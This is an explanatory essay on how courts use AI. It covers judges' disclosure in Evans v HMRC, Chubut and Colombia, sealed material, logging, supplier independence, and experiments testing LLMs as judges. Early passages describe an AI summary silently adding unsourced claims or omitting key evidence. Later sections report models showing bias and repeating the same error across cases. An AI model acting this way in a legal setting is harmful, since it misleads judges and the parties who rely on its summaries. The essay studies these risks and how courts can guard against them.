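An LLM can do the same thing less visibly. When asked to summarise the fraud file, it might add that finance directors normally telephone a new supplier before the first payment. That may be true, but no witness has said so. Switching off web access does not prevent this, because the statement comes from the model's training. The statement is also harder to notice than a web page, since it has no source and may appear in the same sentence as facts from the file.

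**Outside sources of law.** English judges may look for cases that neither side cited. In *Stanley Cole (Wainfleet) v Sheridan* (2003), the Court of Appeal held that relying on such a case without inviting argument makes a hearing unfair only if the case was central to the decision and the losing side had no real chance to address it. A judge who finds a case through an AI search can therefore keep the search private, but should let both sides argue about the case if the ruling depends on it.

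In *Al-Medenni v Mars UK* (2005), an injured factory worker won at trial on an explanation of the accident that no party had put forward. The Court of Appeal set the judgment aside because the company had not had a fair chance to respond to that explanation.

Tools that look for contradictions and patterns could often lead judges to rely on points that neither side has raised. Suppose a payment above £25,000 needs a second signature. In the civil trial, the tool shows the judge that each of the eleven payments after the clerk's warning was for about £24,500, while earlier ones were usually larger. Every figure is in the file, but neither side has mentioned the change. The judge may infer that the director was avoiding scrutiny. The director might reply that the solicitor had told him to keep payments small until someone had checked the supplier. If nobody tells him about the inference, he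 could lose the case because of it without having had the chance to give this explanation.

The judge can remedy this without disclosing the tool's report, by telling both sides that the payments seem to change in size after 4 March and asking what they make of it.

That remedy does not work for omissions. If a summary leaves out the email to the solicitor, the judge has no point to raise, and the director's barrister has no reason to suspect a gap. The barrister would notice the gap within minutes if shown the summary. There is therefore a strong case for showing the parties the summary itself when it covers disputed evidence, ideally before the hearing. Each side will try to improve the wording in its favour, but a judge could limit them to a page of corrections. English judges already do something similar at the end of a case, when they send lawyers a draft judgment to correct typing errors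 and obvious mistakes.

### VP Evans v HMRC

The first British judge known to have disclosed using AI in a published decision did so in the First-tier Tribunal case *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025). Irish Legal News' *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling* describes the decision as apparently the first of its kind. The case involved eleven appeals over capital gains tax on offshore trusts, with about £15 million at stake. The taxpayers wanted HMRC, the tax authority, to hand over five categories of documents.

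Judge Christopher McNall decided the application without a hearing, as the parties had agreed. He ordered HMRC to search again for tax returns and trust forms, and to disclose a narrower range of correspondence than the taxpayers had asked for. He refused the request for HMRC's internal documents and its exchanges with foreign tax authorities.

At the end of the decision he explained that he had used Copilot Chat, through the judiciary's secure platform, mainly to summarise the documents. He had treated the summaries as a first draft and satisfied himself that they were accurate. He had not used AI for legal research. He relied on a 2024 practice direction that encourages tribunals to use any tools that help them produce decisions quickly.

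McNall thought the application suited AI because it was a separate procedural matter, the parties had put their whole positions in writing, and he did not have to hear evidence or decide whether anyone was honest. He accepted that judges are not generally obliged to describe their preparatory work, but thought it appropriate to do so here. He applied the test from an earlier tax case, *Medpro Healthcare v HMRC*, that a fair reading of the decision must show that the judge brought independent judgment to the issues. He wrote that the weighing of the arguments had been "entirely mine".

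His main safeguard was the choice of task. The parties had written most of what the tool summarised, and the decision sets out their arguments, so either side could see if he had misunderstood them. This safeguard would be much weaker in a fraud trial with disputed evidence. The parties learned that he had used AI only when they received the decision, and the published text does not include the summaries.

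The dispute shows why access matters. McNall doubted HMRC's search partly because the taxpayers held eight documents from 2002 that were missing from HMRC's list. They could show the list was incomplete because they had both the list and their own copies. A party who has the case file but never sees the judge's summary cannot make the same comparison.

### The conviction annulled in Chubut

In October 2025, an appeal court in Esquel, in the Argentine province of Chubut, annulled a man's theft conviction and his prison sentence of two and a half years. The trial judge's written judgment still included a chatbot's note that point IV was re-edited, "without citations and ready to copy and paste" (translated).

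The appeal court objected that the judge appeared to have handed over part of the reasoning to a chatbot, and that nobody could reconstruct how much. There was no record of what the judge had asked or which material the chatbot had received. A convicted person is entitled to reasons from the judge who heard the case, and an appeal court has to be able to follow those reasons. The appeal court did not object to every use of AI by judges, but the province's highest court had already told them not to delegate decisions to it.

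The appeal court ordered a new trial before a different judge. It did not have to find that the man was innocent or that the chatbot had made a mistake about the evidence. The judge may have used the chatbot only to tidy finished reasons, but the court could not uphold the conviction on that basis because no record could confirm it. Retrying a months-long fraud case for the same reason would be extremely expensive.

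The court learned of the chatbot only because the judge overlooked one sentence. If he had deleted that sentence, the same reasoning might have been upheld on appeal.

### Colombia's judgment T-323 of 2024

In the Colombian case, a mother wanted her autistic son's health insurer to waive the fees for his therapies and pay for his transport. In January 2023, an appeal judge in Cartagena upheld a ruling in the boy's favour and included in the judgment four questions he had put to ChatGPT, with its answers. He had asked whether the law exempted an autistic child from the fees. He had also asked whether courts should grant claims of this kind, which comes close to asking how to decide the case.

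In August 2024, the Constitutional Court considered whether the judge's use of ChatGPT had deprived the parties of a decision by a lawful judge or of fair treatment of the evidence. It found no breach because he had decided the case and given his reasons under Colombian law before he used the chatbot, so it had not replaced him.

The court then set out principles for all judges, including transparency, privacy, verification, human control and a ban on replacing human reasoning. Transparency means that judges should disclose that they used AI and how. The court also called on the body that administers the judiciary to issue guidelines, which followed in December 2024.

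The insurer and the Constitutional Court could examine what the judge had asked because the questions and answers were transcribed. It is harder to verify that a judge decided before consulting the tool. The order of paragraphs in a judgment does not prove the order in which the judge thought. In the Spanish experiments by Agudo and colleagues, people who had judged first still changed their answers after seeing a wrong AI assessment. A dated note written before the judge consulted the tool would be better evidence of what the judge had first decided.

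| Case | What the judge used AI for | Fault or safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Evans | Summaries of written submissions | Safeguards: a suitable task, a secure tool, checking and disclosure |
| Chubut | Text for the reasons for a conviction | Fault: apparent delegation, with no way to trace it |
| Colombia | Four legal questions, copied into the judgment | Safeguard: the judge had already reasoned the decision |

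### How much should a judge disclose?

A statement only that a judge "used AI" would tell the parties very little, particularly now that ordinary legal databases contain AI functions. McNall's note was only a few paragraphs long, but it was useful because he named the tool, described the task, explained how he checked the output, and said what he had not used AI for.

The parties cannot easily find out for themselves whether a judge has used AI. In August 2025, a different part of the First-tier Tribunal ordered HMRC to reveal whether it had used AI to reject claims for research tax credits (Craggs, 2025, *Tribunal orders HMRC to disclose whether it used AI in R&D claims*). A Mr Elsbury had made a freedom of information request after noticing how uniform the rejection letters were. HMRC argued that an answer could help fraudsters, but the tribunal gave more weight to the public interest in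 transparency. Parties cannot use such a request to learn about a judge's own work, because the Freedom of Information Act does not cover judges and exempts court records. A taxpayer may therefore be able to force HMRC to reveal its use of AI, but must rely on the judge hearing the appeal to volunteer the same information.

Voluntary disclosure also gives judges an incentive to stay silent, because disclosing AI use gives the losing side something to complain about. A short standard note for every AI summary of evidence would remove that incentive and be far less intrusive than publishing drafts.

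### Sealed and privileged material

Judges cannot always show AI output to the parties, because they see some documents that one side is not allowed to see. In a fraud prosecution, the Crown may ask the judge to let it withhold the identity of an informer. In a civil claim, the judge may have to inspect a lawyer's advice to decide whether it is privileged. A judge who rules that a document must stay secret is expected to disregard it when deciding the case.

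If an informer's secret statement and the trial papers are in the same searchable collection, a later request for "everything about the supplier" may bring up both. The tool's answer could then give the judge a fact that the defence has never seen, without showing that it came from the secret file. Courts need to keep such material in a separate collection and prevent the tool from carrying memory between the two.

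The more familiar danger is a leak to outsiders. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) reminds judges not to enter private information into public AI tools. According to Today's Family Lawyer's *Judicial guidance on AI*, a judge who does so by accident should contact the leadership judge and the Judicial Office, and report any disclosure of personal details as a data incident. The justice minister Sarah Sackman told parliament that the judges' secure version of Copilot had undergone a data protection impact assessment (Sackman (2025), in *Courts*).

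The requirement to keep data in the United Kingdom helps, but the data's location does not determine who can demand it. Under the American CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can require a provider within their jurisdiction to produce data it controls, wherever that data is stored. The data would be better protected if only the court held the encryption keys, but a model hosted by the supplier normally has to process the text unencrypted.

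Contract terms matter as much as geography. Ho and Martin, two Stanford legal scholars, warn in *An AI Playground for the Courts* (2026) that turning off training on a personal account does not stop the company from keeping the data for abuse checks or personalisation. They want contracts under which the supplier retains nothing. A judge's prompts can reveal which argument the judge finds difficult, and an AI company with a case before that judge could use this information to change its strategy.

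### Logs and silent updates

Appeal courts need a record of how the judge used the tool. Suppose the director appeals because he believes the judge relied on a summary that left out the solicitor email. The appeal court would want the judge's instructions, the list of files the tool received, the output, the date and the exact version of the model. If the court keeps this log itself, the supplier can still operate with zero retention.

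The log should also include the tool's intermediate steps. Ho and Martin had Claude Fable 5 examine objections to a change in American environmental rules. In 18 minutes it found a collection of 88,800 public comments, read more than 500,000 words of them and wrote a memorandum with references. The memorandum was a useful start, but the steps showed that the model had retrieved only the top ten results for each search. A judge who read only the memorandum would not have known that most of the comments might be missing.

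A full log of a judge's questions is close to a record of private deliberation. If the parties could read it in every case, judges would stop asking exploratory questions or ask them elsewhere. A reasonable compromise would be for the court to seal the log and an appeal court to open it when a party shows a specific reason. In Chubut, such a log might have saved the conviction by showing that the judge had written the reasons first, or it might have confirmed the delegation.

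Storing the output is more important than being able to rerun the tool, because models often give different answers to the same question and suppliers retire old versions.

Updates also make the tests a court ran before approving a tool less reliable. Liu and colleagues found that false citations were more common with GPT-5.1 than with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a newer model is not always safer for a particular task. Scottish Legal News reports that in England and Wales, the steering group assesses new products and uses before they go ahead. If a supplier replaces the model behind Copilot, the product's name and the judge's use of it stay the same, so the group would have to treat the replacement as a new product for its assessment to remain meaningful.

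Retesting a tool after an update requires a large sample. Suppose a tool's summaries contain errors in 2% of statements and an update doubles the rate to 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, a court would need to check about 1,140 statements from each version, at the usual 5% significance level and assuming that errors are independent. A quick trial by a few judges would probably miss it. Contracts should therefore require notice of material changes, as Ho and Martin propose, and the notice should come early enough for the court to test the new version before judges receive it.

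### Private suppliers and judicial independence

Judicial independence has traditionally meant protecting judges from ministers and powerful litigants. Courts that depend on an AI company must also guard against that company's influence, because it decides how the model works, which requests the model rejects and when the model changes.

Natalie Byrom, a former technology adviser to the courts service, examined this dependence in *Delegated by default?*, a report for the Nuffield Family Justice Observatory. According to Hilborne's *Family law AI tools "could make conflict worse"* (2026), she argues that government and the courts service increasingly leave digital justice services to private providers. Earlier reforms had deliberately favoured technology that the public sector built and owned. She attributes the change to tight budgets, disappointing results from a £1 billion court reform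 programme and the rapid arrival of generative AI. She considers existing regulation wholly inadequate, and her recommendations cover governance, transparency and consumer protection, according to ExChange Wales' *Delegated By Default?*.

Hilborne reports that family judges have been using Copilot, although Microsoft warns against using it for anything that might affect a person's legal status or rights. Almost everything a family or criminal court decides affects someone's rights. A court could argue that a checked summary does not itself affect them, since the judge makes the decision. But a court that relies on that argument should get the supplier's agreement in writing, or it may have no claim if the tool fails.

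Byrom also objects that the uses of Copilot emerged piecemeal, through guidance, policy documents and speeches, without a published process. The position statement of October 2026 partly addresses this objection by putting a judge in charge of approving new uses and giving staff a way to raise concerns. Rose quotes the statement as including "governance and transparency" in its approach. Publishing the pilots' error rates would be a good test of that commitment.

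Independent evidence about AI tools is scarce across the justice system. The Nuffield Foundation's *Artificial intelligence and justice*, an evidence review from July 2026, found that deployment was outpacing research into how the tools affect the people the system serves. Only seven of the 45 tools it focused on had any public evaluation data, according to Legal Futures' *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"*. Many performance claims came from the organisations themselves, without a published method. A court cannot easily reject a supplier's product if the supplier provides most of the evidence about it.

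Suppliers could treat judges differently from other customers. Ho and Martin recall that Uber identified officials investigating it and showed them a false version of its app with "phantom cars" that never arrived. They do not allege that an AI company has done this to a court. Still, judges increasingly hear cases about AI products, and a judge who knows only a version restricted for judges may misunderstand the product in dispute. When a supplier is a party, the simplest precaution is to use another company's tool, or none, for that case.

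The Ministry of Justice is developing the planned Crown Court assistants, and the state brings nearly every case in the Crown Court. If officials alone chose which facts a case summary must include, the state would be helping to design what the judge reads in cases it brings, even if ministers never tried to influence verdicts. Judges should approve the instructions for these summaries, and the defence should be able to read them.

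### Build, buy or test first

Ho and Martin propose that the judiciary run its own test environment. The courts would control the screen, the logins, the rules and the records of each test, and reach several companies' models through centrally negotiated contracts. Judges would start with public documents only. They could put the same research question to different models, inspect the sources and intermediate steps, and compare the answers with conventional research. If one judge found a failure, all the others would learn of it.

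Stanford University already runs such a system. It adapted free software and now needs one or two full-time engineers, a part-time employee and some contractors. The models cost tens of thousands of dollars a month for nearly 40,000 students and staff, or roughly a dollar or two each. Courts would probably pay more per person if judges load case files of two million words.

A court that buys a finished legal product from Westlaw or LexisNexis does not have to assemble a legal library, and its engineers have less to maintain. Both services already hold the judgments and maintain citators, and judges are familiar with them. These advantages are substantial for precedent search, where the danger is missing a case or relying on an overruled one.

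Ho and Martin accept them but think it would be a serious mistake to rely on these products alone. When they and their colleagues looked for every federal crime in the US Code, Westlaw's survey tool found fewer than half as many provisions as Google's Gemini Deep Research and invented 121. In a comparison of ten states' laws on open meetings, Claude Fable 5 was substantially more complete and accurate than Westlaw for at least seven states. For Pennsylvania, Westlaw analysed a law on municipal pensions instead of the open meetings law.

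These results come from surveys of statutes, not searches for binding precedent, so they do not show that a general model would beat a legal database at finding *Ivey* or *Barton*. Ho also directs the Stanford laboratory that built a competing tool for statutory research. Both points are reasons for courts to run their own comparisons, which the proposal would allow.

A court can gain more control by running a model on its own computers. South Korea's Supreme Court is developing one for sentencing, trained on internal court data, at a cost of more than $7 million. Such a model stays the same until the court changes it, and sealed papers need not leave the building. But the court must maintain the model and build on those that developers release for others to run. These have usually been weaker than the best commercial models.

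A test environment would make it easier for a court to leave a supplier, although the court would still depend on suppliers because they would own the models. A court that has tested three models on the same files and kept the results can replace one whose terms or quality get worse. It also has much more to bargain with than a court that knows only the assistant bundled with its office software.

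## The argument over whether AI should share in the decision

If a court keeps good logs, tests every update and can change supplier, its AI assistant will be fairly safe, and some people will then ask why the AI should only assist. English rules currently forbid AI from replacing a judge's decision, so the argument is about whether the law should change.

Supporters of a larger role for AI compare it with real judges, who are slow and often disagree. A defendant who spends two years in custody waiting for trial suffers an injustice that a careful judgment cannot undo. Judges also consider things the law tells them to ignore. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) gives the example of bail in New York, where judges should consider only flight risk, but many also consider how serious the charge is. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated in 2018 that basing these decisions on a statistical model's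 predictions could cut jailing rates by 41.9% without increasing crime.

### An appeal in a war crimes case

Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and the independent researcher Shivam Saran tested whether an LLM could do a judge's work. They repeated with GPT-4o an experiment that the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had run with 31 American federal judges and later with 91 law students.

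Everyone decided the same appeal, adapted from a real case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The trial court had convicted a senior officer of aiding war crimes by supporting the army that committed them. The appeal depended on whether the prosecution had to prove that he specifically directed his help towards the crimes.

Spamann and Klöhn varied the earlier appeal decision that participants received and the defendant they judged. Some received a decision that required this proof, which favoured reversing the conviction, and the others received one that did not, which favoured upholding it. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation after the war, or a Serb who showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal. His character had no bearing on the legal question. The earlier decision was persuasive rather than binding, so no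 answer was strictly wrong, but a judge who decided purely on the law would tend to follow it and would treat the two men alike.

Posner and Saran ran each of the four versions 25 times. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from their published statistics.

| Earlier decision favours | Defendant | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upholding | Remorseful | 40% | 91% | 100% |
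| Upholding | Unrepentant | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Reversing | Remorseful | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Reversing | Unrepentant | 88% | 61% | 72% |

When the law favoured upholding the conviction, the judges upheld it every time for the unrepentant man but only 40% of the time for the remorseful one. GPT-4o's decisions hardly differed between the two men. Each of the judges' percentages is based on only about eight people, but the overall effect of sympathy on the judges was statistically significant. The judges also had no more than an hour for a complicated case, and three of them reversed the conviction after writing reasons for upholding it, apparently by mistake. GPT-4o's decisions never contradicted its written reasons in this way.

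The last two rows are less favourable to GPT-4o, and they matter more to criminal defendants. When the law favoured reversal, GPT-4o still upheld 38 of 50 convictions. Posner and Saran suspect a bias towards upholding, which the model may have learned because most appeals fail.

GPT-4o also worked from its own summaries of the earlier decision and the trial judgment, because the trial judgments averaged 164,000 words and did not fit in its context window. The summaries may have made GPT-4o look more impartial by leaving out details that could have swayed it. Posner and Saran repeated the test 14 times with other models and settings, and 12 of the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Some models that could read the full papers did respond to the defendant's character, though not always in his favour.

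Posner and Saran reject the idea that GPT-4o is a better judge than human judges, since that would imply that law students are too. Their argument goes further than the experiment supports, because students could be better at applying a recent precedent to agreed facts and still be much worse at running a trial.

### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a more ordinary case, which Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann had presented to 61 American federal judges. A driver had badly injured his passenger, and the court had already valued her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. The judge only had to decide whether to apply Nebraska law, which allowed the full sum, or Kansas law, which capped it at $250,000.

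Some of the judges had to apply Wyoming law, under which a fixed rule selects the state where the accident happened. Others had to apply South Dakota law, which selects the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both people lived and counted any other choice as an error. They also varied where the accident happened and which of the two people deserved more sympathy, which made eight versions.

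Posner and Saran counted GPT-5's answer as correct in all 200 runs, compared with 52% of the judges' answers. They also found the model's short written opinions clear and accurate in every case. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, while older models scored between 50% and 92%. OpenAI's strongest public model is now GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google has moved on to Gemini 4. These newer models would probably also do well on a question that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro never got wrong.

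The 52% figure probably understates how well the judges did. Posner and Saran doubt that the South Dakota test has only one right answer, because it lets a court weigh several connections with each state. If each version counts equally, the published results imply that judges were right about 77% of the time under the Wyoming rule and 45% under the South Dakota test. GPT-5 still did better than the judges under the clearer Wyoming rule, but by a much smaller margin.

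The judges may also have departed from the law on purpose. They applied the cap in only 31% of cases, though under the official answers it applied in 46%. Fourteen American state supreme courts have struck down caps of this kind, and some of the 61 judges may have thought it unjust to give a disfigured woman a third of her damages. The judges had only 50 minutes and no law clerks. The 200 runs are repeated answers from one model, so they show how consistent it is on this question rather than how well it would do on 200 different questions.

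Neither experiment involved finding facts, which is the main limitation for serious cases. The war crimes appeal came with a statement of agreed facts, and in the accident case an earlier judge had already made all the findings. The results are good evidence that leading LLMs can apply a stated legal rule to settled facts, perhaps more reliably than a judge in a hurry. But in the finance director's trial, the parties disagree mainly about the facts.

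### Bias and inconsistency in the models

A model that ignores sympathy in one case may still be biased in others. Liu (2026) tested five models from 2025 in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, using short invented cases in which only one detail changed. In one, a student lends her iPad to a classmate, who either returns it or breaks it. The damage is not evidence of the student's character, but the models rated her character 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale when the iPad was broken. People in an earlier study raised their ratings by 0.5 points. A court would have to account for this kind of bias when deciding whether to believe a complainant.

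Prestige influenced most of the models less than it influences people. Linking an expert witness to Yale rather than Ohio State changed their ratings of how likely a death sentence was by at most 0.6 points out of 10, compared with 1.5 for people. The models ordered a prestigious employer accused of discrimination to pay about one and a half to three times as much as a less prestigious one, compared with three times for people.

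The case closest to the director's was about an employee who stole from patients, described as either a receptionist or a doctor. The table shows the average sentence in years. Claude Sonnet 4 gave no usable answers.

| Model | Receptionist | Doctor |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 Instant | 3.05 | 3.21 |
| ChatGPT 5 Thinking | 3.40 | 3.35 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.08 | 3.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.94 | 3.67 |

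Only DeepSeek gave the doctor a much harsher sentence, and this may not be bias, because English courts treat a fraud as more serious if the offender abused a position of trust, and patients may trust a doctor more than a receptionist. The differences between models are harder to defend, since the receptionist would serve nearly twice as long under Gemini's sentence as under DeepSeek's for the same theft.

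The study was small, with about ten answers per model for each version, and the human figures came from other studies with different materials. The answers also varied a lot within single models. Ratings of the likelihood of a death sentence ranged from 3 to 9 out of 10, and Gemini's awards in the discrimination case ranged from $20 million to $325 million. Posner and Saran cite an experiment by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which some older models gave inconsistent answers to up to half of the questions about which side should win, even at the setting meant to remove randomness.

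GPT-5's perfect record in the accident case came from choosing between two answers under a stated rule. LLMs may be consistent on questions like that but erratic when they have to choose a number or weigh competing considerations. If so, they are least reliable in the decisions where the law gives judges the most discretion. Nobody has compared the same models on both kinds of question.

### Authority and independence

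Even a perfectly accurate model would face objections of principle. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles everyone to an independent and impartial tribunal established by law. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (2026), Sir Geoffrey Vos, then Master of the Rolls and head of civil justice in England and Wales, called it a "massively difficult question" whether a machine could ever be such a tribunal.

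Parliament could answer part of this objection by passing a law to set up an AI tribunal. Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, pointed out in a speech that parties can also waive some of their Article 6 rights if they do so voluntarily and know what they are giving up (Hilborne 2026, *Sales*).

Making the tribunal independent would be harder. A statute can protect a judge from dismissal, but a company could change thousands of future decisions by updating its model, without persuading anyone. Vos also distinguishes courts from other public bodies. The government may use AI to set someone's pension, but a court is that person's last chance to challenge the amount. If the court used the same model as the pensions office, the challenge would be worth little.

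Posner and Saran doubt that voters would accept a machine they cannot influence through appointments. Their objection is weaker in England, where an independent commission selects the judges. But an AI that decided verdicts in the Crown Court would replace a jury of twelve members of the public.

### Reasons and responsibility

A party who loses is entitled to the real reasons for the decision, but a model's stated reasons may not be the real ones. Sharp (2025), in *The Mayflower Lecture 2025*, warned that opaque "black box" processes could undermine the values that make law legitimate.

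Defenders of AI can reply that the same is true of judges. In the war crimes experiment, sympathy affected the judges' decisions, but none mentioned it in their reasons. The European Court of Human Rights also accepted in *Taxquet v Belgium* (2010) that juries need not give reasons, provided safeguards such as the judge's directions and the questions to the jury allow the accused to understand the verdict.

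The reply is fairly strong on points of law, because an appeal court can test a legal argument whether a person or an AI wrote it. It is much weaker on findings of fact. Appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of a witness, because the judge heard the evidence and the written reasons are supposed to explain how it persuaded the judge. If those reasons do not reflect how the decision was made, the appeal court has no good reason to defer to the judge and might have to hear the witnesses again.

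Training a model to imitate judges more closely would not solve the problem. Posner and Saran point out that a perfect imitation would be swayed by sympathy while writing opinions as if only the law mattered. They find it hard to imagine a democracy accepting such a judge.

Someone must also answer for the result. Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* quotes Birss as calling it "obviously ridiculous" for a judge to blame AI for citing a case that does not exist. Nobody can normally sue an English judge over a decision. The usual remedy is an appeal, which Parliament could also allow against a machine's decision. But a judge gives the decision in public under their own name and may face discipline for misconduct. This gives the losing side a person to hold responsible, though it is hard to measure whether it makes decisions better.

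A compromise in which AI writes the decision and a judge approves it works only if the judge can still find the AI's mistakes, and people who check AI output tend to accept too much of it. Sales also worried that judges who no longer research, analyse and write will eventually lose the ability to check. He said that a system that insists on human checking while removing the training that makes it possible was "not a sustainable model". He suggested that some lawyers, and perhaps judges, may need to train without AI.

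### Mercy

Fixed rules can produce harsh results in cases their drafters did not foresee, and judges often use discretion to soften those results. Posner and Saran suggest that judges may have used the South Dakota test to justify awarding full damages to the injured passenger. If so, GPT-5's perfect score partly reflects a failure to detect, or to act on, an injustice.

But leniency can also come from prejudice. The remorseful defendant in the war crimes case was a Croat and the unrepentant one a Serb, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of remorse on the judges from the effect of nationality. A defendant who is less likeable, or has less in common with the judge, has good reason to prefer a decision-maker that ignores both.

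Designers could try to instruct a model to show mercy, but this failed with GPT-4o. When Posner and Saran told it that real judges respond to sympathy and that it should too, it mentioned the remorseful man's work for reconciliation but dismissed it. When they told it to decide as a legal realist, who looks beyond formal rules to the consequences, it upheld his conviction every time and added policy reasons for the rule. Newer models may follow such instructions better. Someone would still have to write the instruction, and mercy that every defendant receives on the same written terms is another rule.

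### The same mistake in every court

A model used by many courts may repeat the same mistake in all of them, whereas judges' mistakes vary. In the accident experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 50% overall, about the same as the judges, but it was always correct under the South Dakota test and always wrong under the Wyoming rule. Posner and Saran suggest that it chose the state where both people lived whatever the law required. If all Wyoming courts had used it to decide such cases, they would have decided them all incorrectly.

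Suppose that English courts hear 1,000 fraud cases, and that the judges and a model would each decide 50 of them wrongly. The judges' mistakes would be scattered, and conflicting decisions on similar facts would alert lawyers to some of them. The model's mistakes might all affect directors who had relied on an auditor. Every such case would then have the same result, so no conflicting decision would alert lawyers to the problem.

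A repeated mistake is easier to correct once someone finds it, because a single fix covers every future case, while nobody can correct every judge in the country overnight. But the fix comes too late for people already convicted. British courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting in cases that relied on the Post Office's faulty Horizon software. The convictions began in 1999, and Parliament did not pass a law to quash most of the remaining ones until 2024. Horizon only supplied evidence, which a human court could still reject. Courts could reduce the risk of repeated mistakes by using several different models, but models trained on much the same text may share mistakes.

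### Dishonesty, credibility, proof and sentence

To decide whether the finance director was dishonest, the court must first find out what he knew and then apply the standards of ordinary decent people. LLMs might be quite good at predicting those standards, since they learn from enormous amounts of ordinary people's writing. Posner and Saran cite research in which GPT's answers about whether things like bicycles and skateboards count as "vehicles" matched people's answers reasonably well. However, when they asked GPT-4o to predict how 25 federal judges would vote in the war crimes appeal, it predicted that 17 or 18 would uphold the conviction in all four versions, so it missed the effect of sympathy. Jurors are also ordinary people themselves, so they do more than predict what ordinary people would think.

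Public opinion does not help with the earlier question of what the director knew, which depends largely on whether the court believes him.

The best argument for using AI to judge a witness's credibility is that people are bad at it too. In a 2006 review of experiments, the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people correctly told lies from truths only 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. But AI would not necessarily do better in court, because its developers would rarely know which witnesses had lied. A judge who doubts a witness's story can also ask about the doubt and listen to the explanation, while a credibility score gives the witness nothing specific to answer.

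A model could also express its conclusion as a probability of guilt. If it were perfectly calibrated, 5 of every 100 defendants with a score of 95% would be innocent. A court that convicted at that score would be accepting a known rate of wrongful convictions. Juries almost certainly convict some innocent people too, but English judges tell jurors to convict only if they are sure of guilt and do not give them a percentage. At least ten jurors must also normally agree. Running one model twelve times would not provide the same protection, because repeated runs are more like asking one person repeatedly than asking different people, as Posner and Saran say of their own runs.

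AI also has weaknesses in sentencing, although the task looks more suitable for it. English guidelines set ranges for fraud by the amount involved and the offender's role, and two people who commit the same fraud should receive similar sentences. But the models in Liu's study gave quite different sentences for the same theft. Failing to respond to sympathetic facts is also a weakness in sentencing. Remorse was legally irrelevant to the officer's appeal, but an English judge must consider it when sentencing, along with matters such as whether the offender is the only carer for a child.

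Liu suggests a more limited role for AI, flagging decisions that depart from the usual pattern in a way that might indicate bias. A judge could decide the director's sentence and the reasons for it before learning that it was two years longer than in most similar cases. This would avoid anchoring the judge's first view, but it would still push judges towards the average, as a table of past sentences would. The flag should therefore prompt judges to explain an unusual sentence rather than change it.

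### Low-value civil claims

Vos thinks economics will make machine decisions inevitable in routine cases. He predicts that programs will decide many such cases as reliably as judges do. At first, both sides would have to consent, but he expects people to do so automatically once they see how much quicker and cheaper the process is. His example is the calculation of damages for personal injury, which the French legal think tank Le Club des Juristes has recommended as a use for algorithms. Local Government Lawyer's *Courts must prepare for a surge in AI-generated claims* reports that he has also pointed to the 60 million disputes a year that eBay resolves online.

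Vos believes people should give up a human decision only with fully informed consent, and only after a careful public debate and new legislation. He also believes that human judges will still be needed for final appeals about basic legal rights.

Sales similarly suggested in November 2026 that AI could make the first decision in fields such as planning, welfare and low-value civil disputes, with a human court able to review it. He called serious criminal proceedings "plainly a very different matter". Posner and Saran can also imagine AI resolving low-stakes disputes under mechanical rules, subject to human review. Lord Sumption, a retired Supreme Court justice, is more restrictive. He accepts AI for summarising large amounts of material but says it should never displace the human role of judging, according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*.

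The objections of principle are weaker for small claims. A court can order someone to repay £800 that a machine awarded wrongly, but it cannot give back two years in prison. Many small claims depend on a few documents, and there are enough of them for judges to decide a random sample again and publish the machine's error rate. Using a machine may also allow people to get a decision when they would otherwise abandon a claim because of the cost.

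A right of appeal protects people less than it seems to, because few people appeal over small sums. If a machine decides 100,000 claims a year and gets 3% wrong, it makes 3,000 mistakes. If one in ten of the people affected appeals and wins, 2,700 mistakes remain. Human judges may make just as many, so a court should measure both error rates before it switches.

Consent can also be weaker than it looks. A person offered a machine's decision tomorrow or a judge's in a year may feel they have no real choice. A company that brings thousands of debt claims can learn how the machine responds and word its claims accordingly, while the person it sues will probably use the system only once. Most of the Los Angeles debtors never responded to the claims against them, so a court should not treat silence as consent.

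The value of a claim is also a poor guide to how hard it is to decide. England and Wales have a fixed tariff for most minor whiplash injuries, based mainly on how long the injury lasts. Once the court knows the duration, a machine can apply the tariff. But the other side may say the claimant is exaggerating or was never hurt. If the court finds that a claimant with a genuine injury was fundamentally dishonest about the claim, it must normally dismiss the whole claim. A £1,000 whiplash claim can therefore raise the same issue of dishonesty as the director's trial.

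A better rule would send a case to a judge whenever one side seriously disputes the other's honesty, however little money is involved. It would also allow some automation in large cases. In the company's claim against the director, the judge would decide whether he was dishonest and which of the forty payments he must repay, and a machine could then calculate the interest.
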